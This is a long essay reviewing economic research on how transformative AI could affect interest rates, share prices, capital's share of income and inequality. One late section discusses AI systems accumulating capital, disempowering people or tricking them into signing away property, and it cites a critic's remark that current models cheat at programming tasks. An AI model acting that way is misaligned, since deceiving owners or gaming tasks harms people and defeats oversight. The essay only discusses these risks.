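The natural rate of interest is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Most estimates of the US natural rate have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested whether AI caused the rise. They used four models to estimate the natural rate daily from the prices of inflation-linked bonds, then added up its changes in the three-day windows around 26 AI releases up to September 2025, nearly all of them from Andrews and Farboodi's list.

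In those three-day windows, the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the natural rate's overall rise, and Federal Reserve meetings for none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. Most of it came between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so AI is an unlikely explanation for the early part. But investors also learn about AI on other days, for example when companies announce new data centres, and three-day windows would miss a gradual change in beliefs.

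Central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, modestly raised his estimate of the natural interest rate because of higher productivity, and expects AI to increase investment and reduce saving. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, thinks AI will lower costs and inflation, which would allow lower interest rates. According to *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, borrowing to build data centres is already pushing rates up, but weaker investment in housing offsets this for now.

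### Why rates might fall before a boom

Chow and colleagues considered the objection that only a few people would get rich, so everyone else would keep saving. They replied that wealthy investors have the most influence on interest rates, and that an economy growing 30 percent a year would have to benefit most people.

Caleb Maresca's earlier model of a race for AI workers produced very high interest rates, but his newer model supports the objection. In it, AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero, according to *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, Marginal Revolution's summary of the 2026 paper. Shares normally earn about 6 percentage points a year more than safe loans, and in the model this gap grows to more than 20 points.

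The result depends on who owns capital. In Andrews and Farboodi's account, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. Other households hold safer savings and live mainly on their wages, which AI may reduce. They expect to consume less even though the economy is growing faster, so they save more, and their demand for safe bonds pushes the interest rate down.

A small risk of hardship can greatly lower the interest rate a lender wants. Suppose a worker who would otherwise want 3 percent a year to make a ten-year loan thinks there is a 10 percent chance that their consumption will have halved by the time it is repaid. If γ is 2, a dollar would be worth four times as much to them in that case, which raises the average value of each dollar repaid by 30 percent. The worker would therefore accept about 0.4 percent a year. A 10 percent chance of becoming a thousand times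 richer would raise the rate they want by only about 1 percentage point, because a boom can at most make the repayment worthless to them, while hardship can multiply its value.

Shareholders could in principle borrow from these workers until the interest rate rose again. But shareholders' wealth is risky, so they may want safe bonds too. *Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline*, which is about the long fall in interest rates rather than AI, describes how this could happen. As fewer people own the capital, each bears more risk and wants more bonds. Workers also want more bonds as their wages become less stable.

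A saver in Maresca's economy would do badly with safe bonds. At zero interest, $60,000 would still be $60,000 after ten years, while the economy, growing 11 percent a year, would be 2.8 times as large. Shares earning 20 percent a year would turn the same sum into about $370,000, but that return is an average, and shareholders would risk doing much worse.

Maresca's mechanism would work during annual doubling only under much more extreme conditions. After ten doublings, workers would consume less than today only if their share of income had fallen below 0.06 percent, or if governments and owners gave them almost nothing. That could happen under full automation. If workers kept even 1 percent of income, they would be far richer than today, and the argument for high interest rates would apply to them too.

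Evidence on open models fits the idea that ownership matters. Daniel Björkegren, whose work Andrews and Farboodi cite, found that yields fall when companies release models that only they can run, but rise when they release models that anyone can download. If open models spread the gains from AI more widely, more people would expect to be richer and would save less, which would push yields up. But there are few open releases to study, and they differ from closed ones in more than who gains.

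In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), Lustig, Kung and Paron attribute the falling yields to the government's finances. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises but most government spending doesn't, so lenders have less reason to worry about the debt. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion, while mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care, would fall by only $43 billion. Lustig, Kung and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of American government debt by $1.3 trillion, about 4 percent, and could lower yields by about 0.7 points.

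The ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points over fifteen-day windows around 17 AI releases. By one estimate, investors would need to expect only about 0.01 percentage points more growth per release to explain this. Such a small revision is easier to believe than the large fall in expected growth that the simplest model implies.

Some of Andrews and Farboodi's evidence goes against this explanation. The price of insurance against a US government default hardly changed around the releases, and yields on companies' bonds fell too. The effect also depends on Congress not giving away the extra revenue, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003. Even if the explanation is right, it would matter less in an explosive boom. Lustig, Kung and Paron assume that real interest rates rise about one for one with growth in the long run. Once lenders regard the debt as completely safe, faster growth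 can't make the debt any safer, but it can still raise the interest rate.

New goods could also keep rates low. The writer Nicholas Decker argued, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), that if AI brings better and new products, money will be worth more in the future, and people may save more to buy them. Someone with an illness that AI might make curable in ten years has a good reason to save, however rich they expect to be. The argument is most convincing for a few goods that people want badly and that stay expensive.

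### Why share prices can fall when expected growth rises

A share is worth its future dividends, discounted at the return investors require. Faster growth raises both the dividends and the required return, so the share price can rise or fall. If dividends grow at the same rate g as the economy, the present value of each year's dividend is x = β × (1 + g)^(1−γ) times that of the year before. Adding up these present values gives a share price of x ÷ (1 − x) times the latest dividend. The table uses a β of 0.96 and ignores risk.

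| Expected growth per year | Share price as a multiple of the latest dividend, if γ is 1 | If γ is 2 | If γ is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 24 | 16 | 9.5 |
| 30 percent | 24 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 percent | 24 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

When γ is 1, the two effects cancel out. When it is above 1, as most economists assume, share prices fall. When it is below 1, they rise.

Suppose someone buys $60,000 of shares when everyone expects 2 percent growth and γ is 2. The next day, it becomes certain that the economy and all dividends will double every year. The shares fall 94 percent, to about $3,500. They then earn 317 percent a year, so an owner who reinvests the dividends is back to $60,000 after two years. Someone who had kept the money in very short-term loans and bought after the fall would own 17 times as many shares. A shareholder who never sells gets the same dividends whatever happens to the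 price. Those dividends start at $3,750 a year and reach $3.8 million after ten doublings.

Sudden good news about growth can hurt people who bought shares beforehand, especially if they have to sell soon. Long-term fixed-rate bonds would do even worse, because they would lose most of their value and never catch up.

This example takes the dividends as given. In an AK economy, firms can always build more machines at a known cost, and nobody would build them if shares in existing ones sold for much less. Firms would pay out less and invest more, and share prices would stay near the cost of the machines. The figure of $61.4 million for a year's income after ten doublings relies on share prices staying near that cost. The danger is greatest for shares that cost far more than the machines and buildings behind them, as shares in many technology companies do.

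Interest rates also change for reasons other than growth. *Equity Duration and Interest Rates* (Gormsen and Lazarus, 2025) divides changes in long-run real rates into changes in expected growth, uncertainty and impatience, meaning how much people discount the future. Only changes in impatience pass fully into the return that shares have to offer. A rise in rates caused by expected growth should therefore hurt share prices less than an equal rise caused by impatience, because dividends are growing too.

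Extinction risk makes share prices even harder to interpret, because it lowers them regardless of growth. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, nor the shares of the chip maker Nvidia moved much around AI releases. That could mean the opposing effects cancelled out, or that the releases didn't change investors' expectations about profits.

Shares in AI companies can be expensive even if their buyers fear AI, because buyers may use them as insurance against losing income to it. *Hedging the Singularity*, the paper AI agents generated for Chen, calculates how much extra they would pay for that insurance. With risk aversion (γ) at 4, a dollar is worth about three times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen by a quarter. If the yearly chance of such a fall is 1 percent, AI shares sell for roughly twice as much per dollar of dividends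 as other shares.

Chen suggests that some investors have paid high prices for technology shares since 2023 as protection against a future in which they are worse off. But investors who expected AI companies to earn large profits would also pay high prices, and we can't tell the two motives apart from the prices alone. High prices for AI shares are therefore weak evidence that investors expect the whole economy to boom.

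### What prices can show about annual doubling

Investors might think annual doubling is possible without being sure of it. The table shows the real interest rate on a ten-year loan when the economy could either keep growing by 2 percent a year or immediately start a ten-year boom. It uses Chow and colleagues' settings and assumes that everyone shares equally in the boom.

| Chance of a boom | Real rate if the boom means 30 percent growth | If it means annual doubling |
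|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 5 percent | 3.5 percent | 3.6 percent |
| 20 percent | 5.1 percent | 5.4 percent |
| 50 percent | 9.5 percent | 10.4 percent |
| Certain | 31 percent | 102 percent |

Real rates near 3 percent are good evidence that investors aren't confident of annual doubling within ten years, as long as they expect to share in it. If the real rate without AI would be 2 percent, an actual rate of 2.9 percent is consistent with about an 8 percent chance of such a boom. If the rate without AI would be 3 percent, the implied chance is zero. Economists can't measure the rate without AI precisely enough to tell which is right. With γ at 2, the same formula gives a real rate of 5.1 percent even without a boom, well above the actual rate.

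A chance of annual doubling lowers bond prices by nearly the same amount as an equal chance of 30 percent annual growth. Repayment of a ten-year loan is worth very little to a lender who has become 14 times richer, and almost nothing to one who has become a thousand times richer. Bond prices would therefore show how fast a boom investors expected only if they were nearly certain of one.

Longer bonds cover later booms, but the same chance of a boom raises their yields less. A 20 percent chance of a boom that made a 30-year bond worthless to its owner would raise its yield from 3 percent to only about 3.8 percent, because the loss is spread over 30 years instead of 10. The Treasury doesn't sell bonds longer than 30 years, so its bond prices contain little information about growth after the 2050s.

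Prices reflect only what investors believe, and most forecasters have underestimated AI's progress so far. Investors who expect a boom have limited ways to correct prices, since banks won't lend millions of dollars to someone earning $60,000 a year against an income that may never arrive. Large funds can bet against long-term bonds, but they could lose money for years while they wait. Even if rates rose sharply, bond prices alone wouldn't show whether investors expected AI to make them rich or to kill them.

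## The case that almost all income would go to owners of capital

If machines could do every job, people's incomes would depend mainly on what they owned. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, Phil Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that capital's share of income would then approach 100 percent. They therefore predict that the rich families who save most would end up with nearly everything, unless governments taxed capital heavily. They don't say when full automation will arrive. They count automation as full once buyers accept machine-made alternatives as reasonable substitutes for what people make, even if people keep working.

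### Why accumulation has not done this before

Trammell and Patel adapted their title from *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, a 2013 book by the French economist Thomas Piketty. They summarise it as arguing that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts this. Piketty calls this a common simplification in *Putting Distribution Back at the Center of Economics* (2015). In *About Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2015), he explains that inequality settles at a finite level because chance events, such as having many heirs or investing badly, keep reshuffling fortunes. That level depends on the gap between the return on capital and the growth rate. In his simulations, widening the gap from 2 to 3 percentage points raises the richest 1 percent's share of wealth from 20–30 percent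 to 50–60 percent, roughly its level in Europe before the First World War.

Trammell and Patel mainly dispute Piketty's view of the capital share. They compare capital to oases in a desert. Suppose ten wells each earn their owners $100 a day. If the owners dig ten more and the price of water falls by 60 percent, the twenty wells together earn $800 a day, down from $1,000. Each owner gains by digging, but the owners as a group lose, and everyone who drinks benefits. Adding machines has had a similar effect, with workers getting the benefit.

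How much the capital share changes depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. When capital per worker grows by a factor of k, the ratio of the capital share to the labour share changes by a factor of k^((σ−1)/σ). The table starts from a capital share of 40 percent and holds the workforce and technology constant.

| Capital per worker (today = 1) | Capital share if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.9 | If σ = 2 |
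|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 percent | 38 percent | 49 percent |
| 10 | 0.3 percent | 34 percent | 68 percent |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 24 percent | 95 percent |

In practice, technology has made each worker more productive at about the same pace as capital has grown, so capital's share of income has moved far less than the first column implies.

Most estimates put σ below 1, as Jones and Tonetti also noted. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. They averaged 0.9, but correcting for two problems of method and for publication bias, the tendency for some results to be published more often than others, lowered the average to 0.3. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) put the American figure between 0.45 and 0.87. These estimates differ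 widely, but at all of them, accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income.

Trammell and Patel add other evidence. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors mostly look for ways to save labour, as we would expect if labour is the scarce input. And if σ had always been above 1, each advance in technology could have permanently raised the growth rate, but the leading economies have grown fairly steadily.

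Some facts point the other way. In the mid-twentieth century, Britain and France had unusually little capital relative to output, yet the capital share dipped when it should have risen. Trammell and Patel suggest that heavy regulation of capital may explain this, and they cite work by the economist Matthew Rognlie in which the anomaly disappears once the figures exclude housing and allow properly for depreciation. The American capital share has also risen lately, to as much as 44 percent in business outside farming. But even Piketty doesn't attribute the recent rise mainly to machines replacing workers. He prefers to explain it mainly by property prices, energy and bargaining power, and says only that robots may become important later. The two sides therefore agree more about the past than the essay suggests.

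### What full automation would change

Once machines can drive, the haulage firm's spare lorries all earn money, and capital and labour become gross substitutes. If σ rose to 2 and capital per worker then doubled every year for ten years, the capital share would go from 40 to about 95 percent. Total wages would be 13 times as high as before, so workers wouldn't be poor, but they would receive only about 5 percent of total income.

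Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that a rising capital share need not reach 100 percent. It would do so only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital kept growing faster than labour forever. Capital would keep growing that fast only if its return after depreciation stayed above the 3 to 5 percent a year that savers require, no matter how much capital had accumulated. Scarce land or rapid obsolescence could push the return below that level and stop accumulation with the capital share at perhaps 60 or 70 percent.

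Albrecht is right that this middle outcome is possible, even in a boom. If σ were only 1.2, ten annual doublings of capital per worker would raise the capital share to 68 percent. But people would keep accumulating capital during those ten years, because it can't double every year unless they want to own more of it. The objection is therefore strongest for a slow transition, or for the period after a boom has reached physical limits.

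Owners of capital or land would still receive most of the gains if competition wiped out AI suppliers' profits. Investors in railways and computers learned that a technology can transform the economy without enriching the firms that supply it. Trammell and Patel agree that most of the gains from a new technology usually go to the owners of whatever people use alongside it. But when labour earns almost nothing, those owners are other owners of capital or land. If competition instead cuts prices, people benefit in proportion to what they spend, and most people would need capital income to spend anything.

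The economist Garett Jones argues that if capital became as plentiful as air, it would have no price, so its share of income would be zero. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dos Capital* that if machines and people were perfect substitutes, wages would then be zero too. Jones's argument is a reason to doubt that AI companies will stay profitable, but not to expect good wages.

### Who owns the capital now

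The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and at 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everybody owned the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to 0.75. The highest on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own, so they would have no income except what others gave them.

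People don't own the same mix of assets, though, and Trammell and Patel expect companies to gain most from automation. Of the listed shares that American households hold, the richest 1 percent own 54 percent, the next 9 percent own 39 percent and the poorest half own 1 percent. Even if everyone within each group held the same amount, the Gini coefficient for share ownership would be about 0.9, and the true figure is probably well above that.

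In 2022, 42 percent of American families had no shares, even through a retirement account. *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) notes that this was down from 47 percent in 2019, and puts the median holding in the bottom half at only $12,600. If that holding doubled every year along with the economy, it would be worth $12.9 million after ten years, while families without shares would have no such gain.

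Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel think few kinds of capital would benefit less from automation, because a cheap house doesn't help make computers, robots or energy. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. So most of its price pays for a building that wears out, or for being close to other people, which may matter less when nobody has to commute.

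Land could still become valuable. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander includes it among the things whose prices should soar because nobody can make more of them. At the Montana price, though, the fifth of an acre under a typical house is worth $184. Even if its price rose 1,024-fold, it would be worth $188,000, less than half of what the house costs today. Owners in places where people still want to live would do better, and anyone who owns a home at least has somewhere to live.

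Wealth has already become more concentrated as share prices have risen. The richest 1 percent of American households held 22.5 percent of all household wealth in 1990. They now hold 32.5 percent, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, while the bottom half hold 2.3 percent, according to *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the fortunes of the top 0.1 percent have more than doubled since 2019, while those of the rest of the top 1 percent have grown 68 percent.

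In The Straits Times' *Rich Americans had a good 2025. Everyone else fell behind*, the economist Moritz Kuhn calls inequality "a race between the housing market and the stock market". Trammell and Patel expect this effect on a far larger scale, but it is not evidence that machines have begun to replace labour across the economy. In The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*, Piketty told the news service Stateline that the concentration of wealth is "all due to policies" and that politics can reverse it quickly.

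### How the gaps would widen

Trammell and Patel estimate that income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95 if everyone faced the same taxes, avoided bad luck, saved the same fraction and earned the same return. They expect inequality to keep rising instead, because people save different fractions and earn different returns.

Piketty's work gives a rule for how much a family that lives on capital has to save for its wealth to grow as fast as the economy. If capital earns r and the economy grows at g, the family has to reinvest the fraction g/r of its income. With a return of 5 percent and growth of 1 percent, that is a fifth. In the earlier example of annual doubling, capital earned 265 percent, so the fraction is about 38 percent.

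Suppose two families each own $100,000 of capital when that boom begins. One reinvests 30 percent of its income each year and the other reinvests 50 percent.

| Years | Family that reinvests 30 percent | Family that reinvests 50 percent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 1 |
| 1 | $179,500 | $232,500 | 1.3 |
| 5 | $1.9 million | $6.8 million | 3.6 |
| 10 | $34.7 million | $462 million | 13 |

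The thriftier family consumes less in the first two years and more in every year after that. Over a decade, the other family becomes 347 times richer, but its share of the world's capital falls by two thirds. At an ordinary return of 5 percent, the same difference in saving would take about 260 years to produce this gap, and by then wages, marriages and bad investments would probably have obscured it.

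Unequal returns would widen the gap. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned much higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. Good investment research has a fixed cost, and spending $100,000 a year on it takes 10 percentage points off the return on $1 million but only 0.01 points off the return on $1 billion. If small investors earned 90 percent a year and large ones 110 percent, after ten years each dollar the large investors started with would have grown to 2.7 times as much as each dollar the small investors started with.

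Small savers also can't buy some of the fastest-growing companies. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. They attribute the trend to the growing importance of technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. Small investors offer less for shares in such firms because, unlike big investors, they can't examine a firm closely before buying. Extreme inequality would reinforce the trend, because a firm has little reason to list its shares if the public has hardly any money to invest.

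Their example was Elon Musk's AI company xAI, whose shares Americans couldn't buy in their retirement accounts. That changed in June 2026, when SpaceX, which now combines Musk's rocket and AI businesses, began trading. The listing made Musk the world's first trillionaire, so much of the growth had happened before the public could invest.

AI might narrow the gap in returns between small savers and the rich by making good advice cheap and private firms easier to value. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) suggests that a state fund could invest for everyone and get the same terms as large investors. Whether small savers catch up depends on such arrangements, but it is hard to see why they would ever earn higher returns than the rich.

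Today, new fortunes regularly overtake old ones because founders and early employees own much of a young company. Trammell and Patel expect this to end once machines do the founder's work too, because the machines' owners would then collect the founder's reward.

People who take no risk would also fall behind, as would people who take too much. Suppose an investment is equally likely to triple your stake or lose it all. Someone who puts in a quarter of their wealth each time grows about 6 percent richer per round in the long run. Someone who puts in half grows no richer, and someone who puts in everything is soon ruined. A quarter is the share given by the Kelly rule, which maximises long-run growth. If people save alike and have the same opportunities, those who roughly follow this rule eventually own nearly everything.

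### Inheritance and catching up

Most people now build wealth by working when young and saving for old age. Without wages to save, the young would rely on gifts, bequests or benefits. A child's eventual wealth would depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. If lives also grew longer, people might be many times richer in their last decades than earlier in life. Trammell and Patel think parents might respond by giving much more while they are alive.

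In the past, families lost fortunes by spending them or dividing them. Alexander points out that if a fortune is split among four children, who each have four children, each grandchild inherits a sixteenth. Very high returns weaken the effect of dividing a fortune. Heirs who received a quarter each and reinvested 50 percent, as in the example, would regain the original fortune's share of world wealth in about nine years, long before they had to divide it again. But heirs who spent their inheritance could never earn it back.

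Rich families would therefore have good reason to put their wealth in trusts that stop heirs from spending it quickly, and AI agents might enforce such rules more reliably than people can. Charitable foundations would also grow. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, but at a 265 percent return, a foundation that spent only that much would grow to 3.6 times its size every year.

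Inequality between countries would follow the same pattern. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had many workers whom better equipment could make far more productive. If machines can do the work, a large workforce is no longer an advantage. Countries' relative incomes would then be roughly proportional to the capital their people owned at the start. A country with a twentieth of another's capital per person would continue to have about a twentieth of its income per person.

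Natural resources are the main exception. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, so the poorest countries would get only that share even if they owned all of them. Foreigners also own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of those in South Africa.

Trammell and Patel expect the share of income going to natural resources to stay low for a long time, though it should approach 100 percent once solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Annual doubling would bring that point much closer, because energy use would reach the limit of the Earth's solar power in about a decade unless production became more energy-efficient. Sunny countries with plenty of empty land might then become rich, unless they had already sold it.

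### Whether the owners would keep their capital

Mowshowitz accepts that these conclusions follow from the assumptions but finds several of the assumptions unlikely. The conclusions require people to remain the main owners of capital and to stay in control of machines cleverer than they are. They also require everyone to respect property claims of any size indefinitely.

Trammell and Patel reason that the most patient saver ends up with everything, which casts doubt on the first assumption. An AI system that could own property and didn't consume would be more patient than any person. If it began with a thousandth of the world's capital and reinvested an annual return of 265 percent, while everyone else's capital doubled each year, it would own 29 percent of the total after ten years and more than half after twelve. Governments could forbid AI systems to own anything, but Mowshowitz thinks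 this would make it hard for them to do business.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) similarly argues that people wouldn't keep their position by default in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned everything at the start. The researcher Jan Kulveit explains in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, which AI systems would understand far better than people could. All human investors would then be like small savers today, who can't tell which private firms are worth buying.

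Others doubt that property rights would still matter. *On Owning Galaxies* describes them as entries in government databases that last only while someone powerful enforces them. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish were stronger and took their gold. By this reasoning, a superintelligent AI could ignore human ownership or trick people into signing it away. And an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

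Alexander answered in the comments that nobody gets anything if AI turns against people, but that AI could also keep doing roughly what its developers intend. Current developers write rules that tell it to serve its users, obey the law and defer to the company. If that approach succeeded, today's institutions would carry over into the new economy, and people might never abolish money. A critic objected that current models still cheat at programming tasks, so they haven't absorbed their rules. Alexander replied that he was describing what might happen if people solve that problem, not claiming that they had.

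Owners can lose their wealth even without AI. Private wealth in Europe was worth six to seven years of national income before the First World War and two to three years in the 1950s, after war, nationalisation and inflation had destroyed much of it. Alexander thinks governments are quite likely to tax large fortunes enough to keep them from growing faster than the economy. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson expects ideas about property to change considerably as goods become abundant.

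These doubts weaken the prediction that a few families would own almost everything forever. They give no reason to expect wages to recover, so people without capital would be no better off unless whoever took control chose to share. Saving would still be worthwhile. If there were only an even chance that the law still protected a saver's shares after the boom, their expected value would fall by half, which is a small loss compared with a 1,024-fold gain.

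### Whether shares of wealth matter if everyone is rich

Mowshowitz would happily accept a thousand times his current wealth, and freedom from ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. Alexander jokes in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* that someone who fails to get rich might end up with just a moon, as a gift from a generous AI executive. The family that reinvested 30 percent lost two thirds of its share but was still 347 times richer. For most people with some capital, the absolute gain from annual doubling would be far larger than the relative loss.

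Thompson doubts that this would satisfy everyone, because people judge their lives against other people's, and social media already shows them the richest people in the world. Evidence that inequality makes people unhappy is mixed. Mowshowitz cites a recent review of many studies that found no association between economic inequality and poor wellbeing or mental health. But those studies compared people living with today's levels of inequality, so they don't show what would happen at a Gini coefficient of 0.95.

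Some economists say consumption matters more than wealth and is more evenly spread. CBS News reports an estimate that the top 10 percent of American earners did nearly half of all consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, while the richest 10 percent of households held about two thirds of the wealth. Piketty replies that consumption is a poor measure for the very rich, because food and clothes are a tiny part of a large fortune and most of the money goes on influence, prestige and power. If so, people could have everything they needed and still lose any say in how the world is run.

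### Whether money would buy more influence than ever

This point was central to the essay by Rudolf Laine that Alexander was answering in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He argued that it is hard to turn money into results now, because talented people are rare, hard to identify and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. His example is Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, which started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX beat it easily. If AI workers could do everything that talented people do, anyone with enough money could run thousands of copies of the best one.

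The same change would close the usual routes to influence for people who start without money. A poor but gifted scientist, founder or writer would compete with machines that richer people could buy. Governments would also have less reason to look after their citizens. For two centuries, states have gained from educating people and giving them some freedom, because skilled workers made the country strong and could go on strike if treated badly. Laine expects that even a good outcome might resemble a richer and more unequal Norway, with machines in place of oil, where people live well but nobody can move up in society.

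Money would buy more results, but rivals could buy them too. If ten billionaires could each hire the same brilliant AI strategist, none would gain an edge. Success in contests such as elections depends on how much a person can spend compared with everyone else. Someone who has invested $60,000 and keeps pace with the economy would have the same share of total spending power after the boom as before it, one part in five billion. Laine's argument gives the very rich a strong reason to hold on to capital, but an ordinary saver would gain little influence by doing so.

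Alexander answers that ordinary people have more influence now than they could buy later. If the next few years are the last in which human work can make someone rich, they are also the last in which it can change much else, so he would rather people worked on making the outcome good than on getting richer. That is sensible advice for people who already have enough to live on, but it doesn't show that they would keep their influence afterwards.

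Trammell and Patel suggest that people may keep power even when nobody needs their work, because they can still do damage. Trammell and Patel hope society could spread enough of this power to do damage for ordinary people to demand a say in laws and in the division of resources, but not enough for anyone to cause a catastrophe. Kulveit finds this unconvincing because engineered viruses endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines, and a government that feared such attacks would have a reason to want fewer people at large, not to give them more power.

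Trammell and Ho find a more reassuring precedent in the large payments that nearly every developed country has made for generations to people who earn little from work, especially the old. They see nothing that would necessarily stop such payments from continuing, though they understand why people would want a firmer guarantee. But pensioners once worked, and workers expect to become pensioners, so both groups have a stake in the system. No country has yet tried to maintain such a system when the people paying for it never expect to need it.

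## The case that income would stay widely shared

Even after machines learn to do every job, people could still earn a good share of total income in wages if customers wanted a person to do some of the work. Failing that, governments could tax the owners of capital and share out the money, though this would depend on who has the power to collect the taxes.

### Why customers might still pay for people

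Starbucks sells one of the most standardised products there is, and machines that could replace many of its baristas have existed for years. The company tried running its shops with fewer staff and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and is now adding baristas. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects something similar across rich economies. As machines make ordinary goods cheap, he argues, people will spend more on human-intrinsic goods, which they value partly because a human provides them. He counts teaching, nursing, therapy, child care and hospitality among these goods, as well as art and live music.

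The argument relies on how spending changed in the past. In 1900 about 40 percent of American workers farmed, and fewer than 2 percent do now. Food became cheap, but people can only eat so much, so they spent their extra income on manufactured goods and later on services. Imas cites an estimate by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that more than 75 percent of such shifts happen because people get richer, and the rest because relative prices change. If so, spending would keep moving towards human-intrinsic goods as incomes rose, even if automation advanced as fast in those industries as elsewhere.

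Richer households already spend this way. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap was wider for eating out, entertainment and education. The industries Imas has in mind employ nearly 50 million Americans. But we can't tell from these figures how much people pay specifically to have a human do the work, because no machine can yet do most of a teacher's or nurse's job.

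Imas's experiments come closer. In one, people offered about twice as much for a product once they learned that some others, picked at random, would have no chance to buy it. In another, where people bid on art prints, making a print the only copy raised its value by 44 percent if a person had made it, but by only 21 percent if AI had. Art is a favourable case, because much of its appeal depends on who made it. In an interview with Patel, Imas, who now directs work on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, said that economists lack the data to settle the matter. They would need to know, for example, how much more patients would pay for a doctor to deliver a diagnosis that a machine had made.

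### How a weak preference could give workers nearly everything

Human-intrinsic goods could dominate spending even if people cared fairly little about them. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell gives an example in which each person's wellbeing is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

K is the amount of machine-made goods a person consumes, and L is the amount of human work they consume. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 to a person's wellbeing and human work at most 1, so nobody needs human work to live well.

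One more unit of machine-made goods adds 10 × e^(−K), and one more unit of human work adds e^(−L). Prices settle in proportion to these two numbers, because otherwise people would gain by buying less of one and more of the other. Labour's share of spending is therefore L × e^(−L) ÷ (L × e^(−L) + 10 × K × e^(−K)). In the table, L stays at 1, since machines don't add to the number of people, and K doubles every year.

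| Year | Machine-made goods per person (K) | Labour's share of spending | Machine-made goods that one unit of human work buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 percent | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 percent | 0.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 33 percent | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 93 percent | 110 |
| 4 | 16 | over 99.9 percent | 327,000 |

Between years 2 and 3, people get twice as many machine-made goods, but an extra unit becomes worth 1/55 as much to them, while an extra hour of human work is still worth exactly what it was at the start. Spending on machine-made goods falls by 96 percent relative to spending on human work.

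Trammell thinks most growth models underrate this possibility because they treat consumer goods and machines as a single product. In those models, a shortage of workers slows the building of machines too. If machines can build machines without human help, their number can double every year while people spend nearly all their income on things like concerts and cooking by other people.

But high wages of this kind would slow measured growth. If machine-made goods doubled every year while human work stayed fixed and labour kept 60 percent of income, output would grow by only 32 percent a year, as in the Cobb-Douglas example. With a labour share of 5 percent, it would grow by 93 percent. Measured output can therefore double every year only if labour's share is close to zero, or if people somehow provide twice as many services each year.

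### Why labour's share might fall to nearly nothing anyway

Trammell doesn't expect the economy to follow his own example. Minerals, unspoilt beaches, historical artefacts, patented products and clear flight paths would stay scarce along with human work, and people could spend their money on any of them instead. Mining alone makes up 1.2 percent of the American economy, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 percent.

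Other goods keep their total value because people use them to compete. An army, a legal team or an advertising budget is worth most when it is bigger than a rival's. If only relative size matters, doubling everyone's supply halves the price, so spending on such goods keeps the same share of income however plentiful they become. That would stop labour's share from approaching 100 percent. If the larger robot army were almost certain to win a war, an extra robot might not lose value as armies grew, and military spending could take an ever larger share of income.

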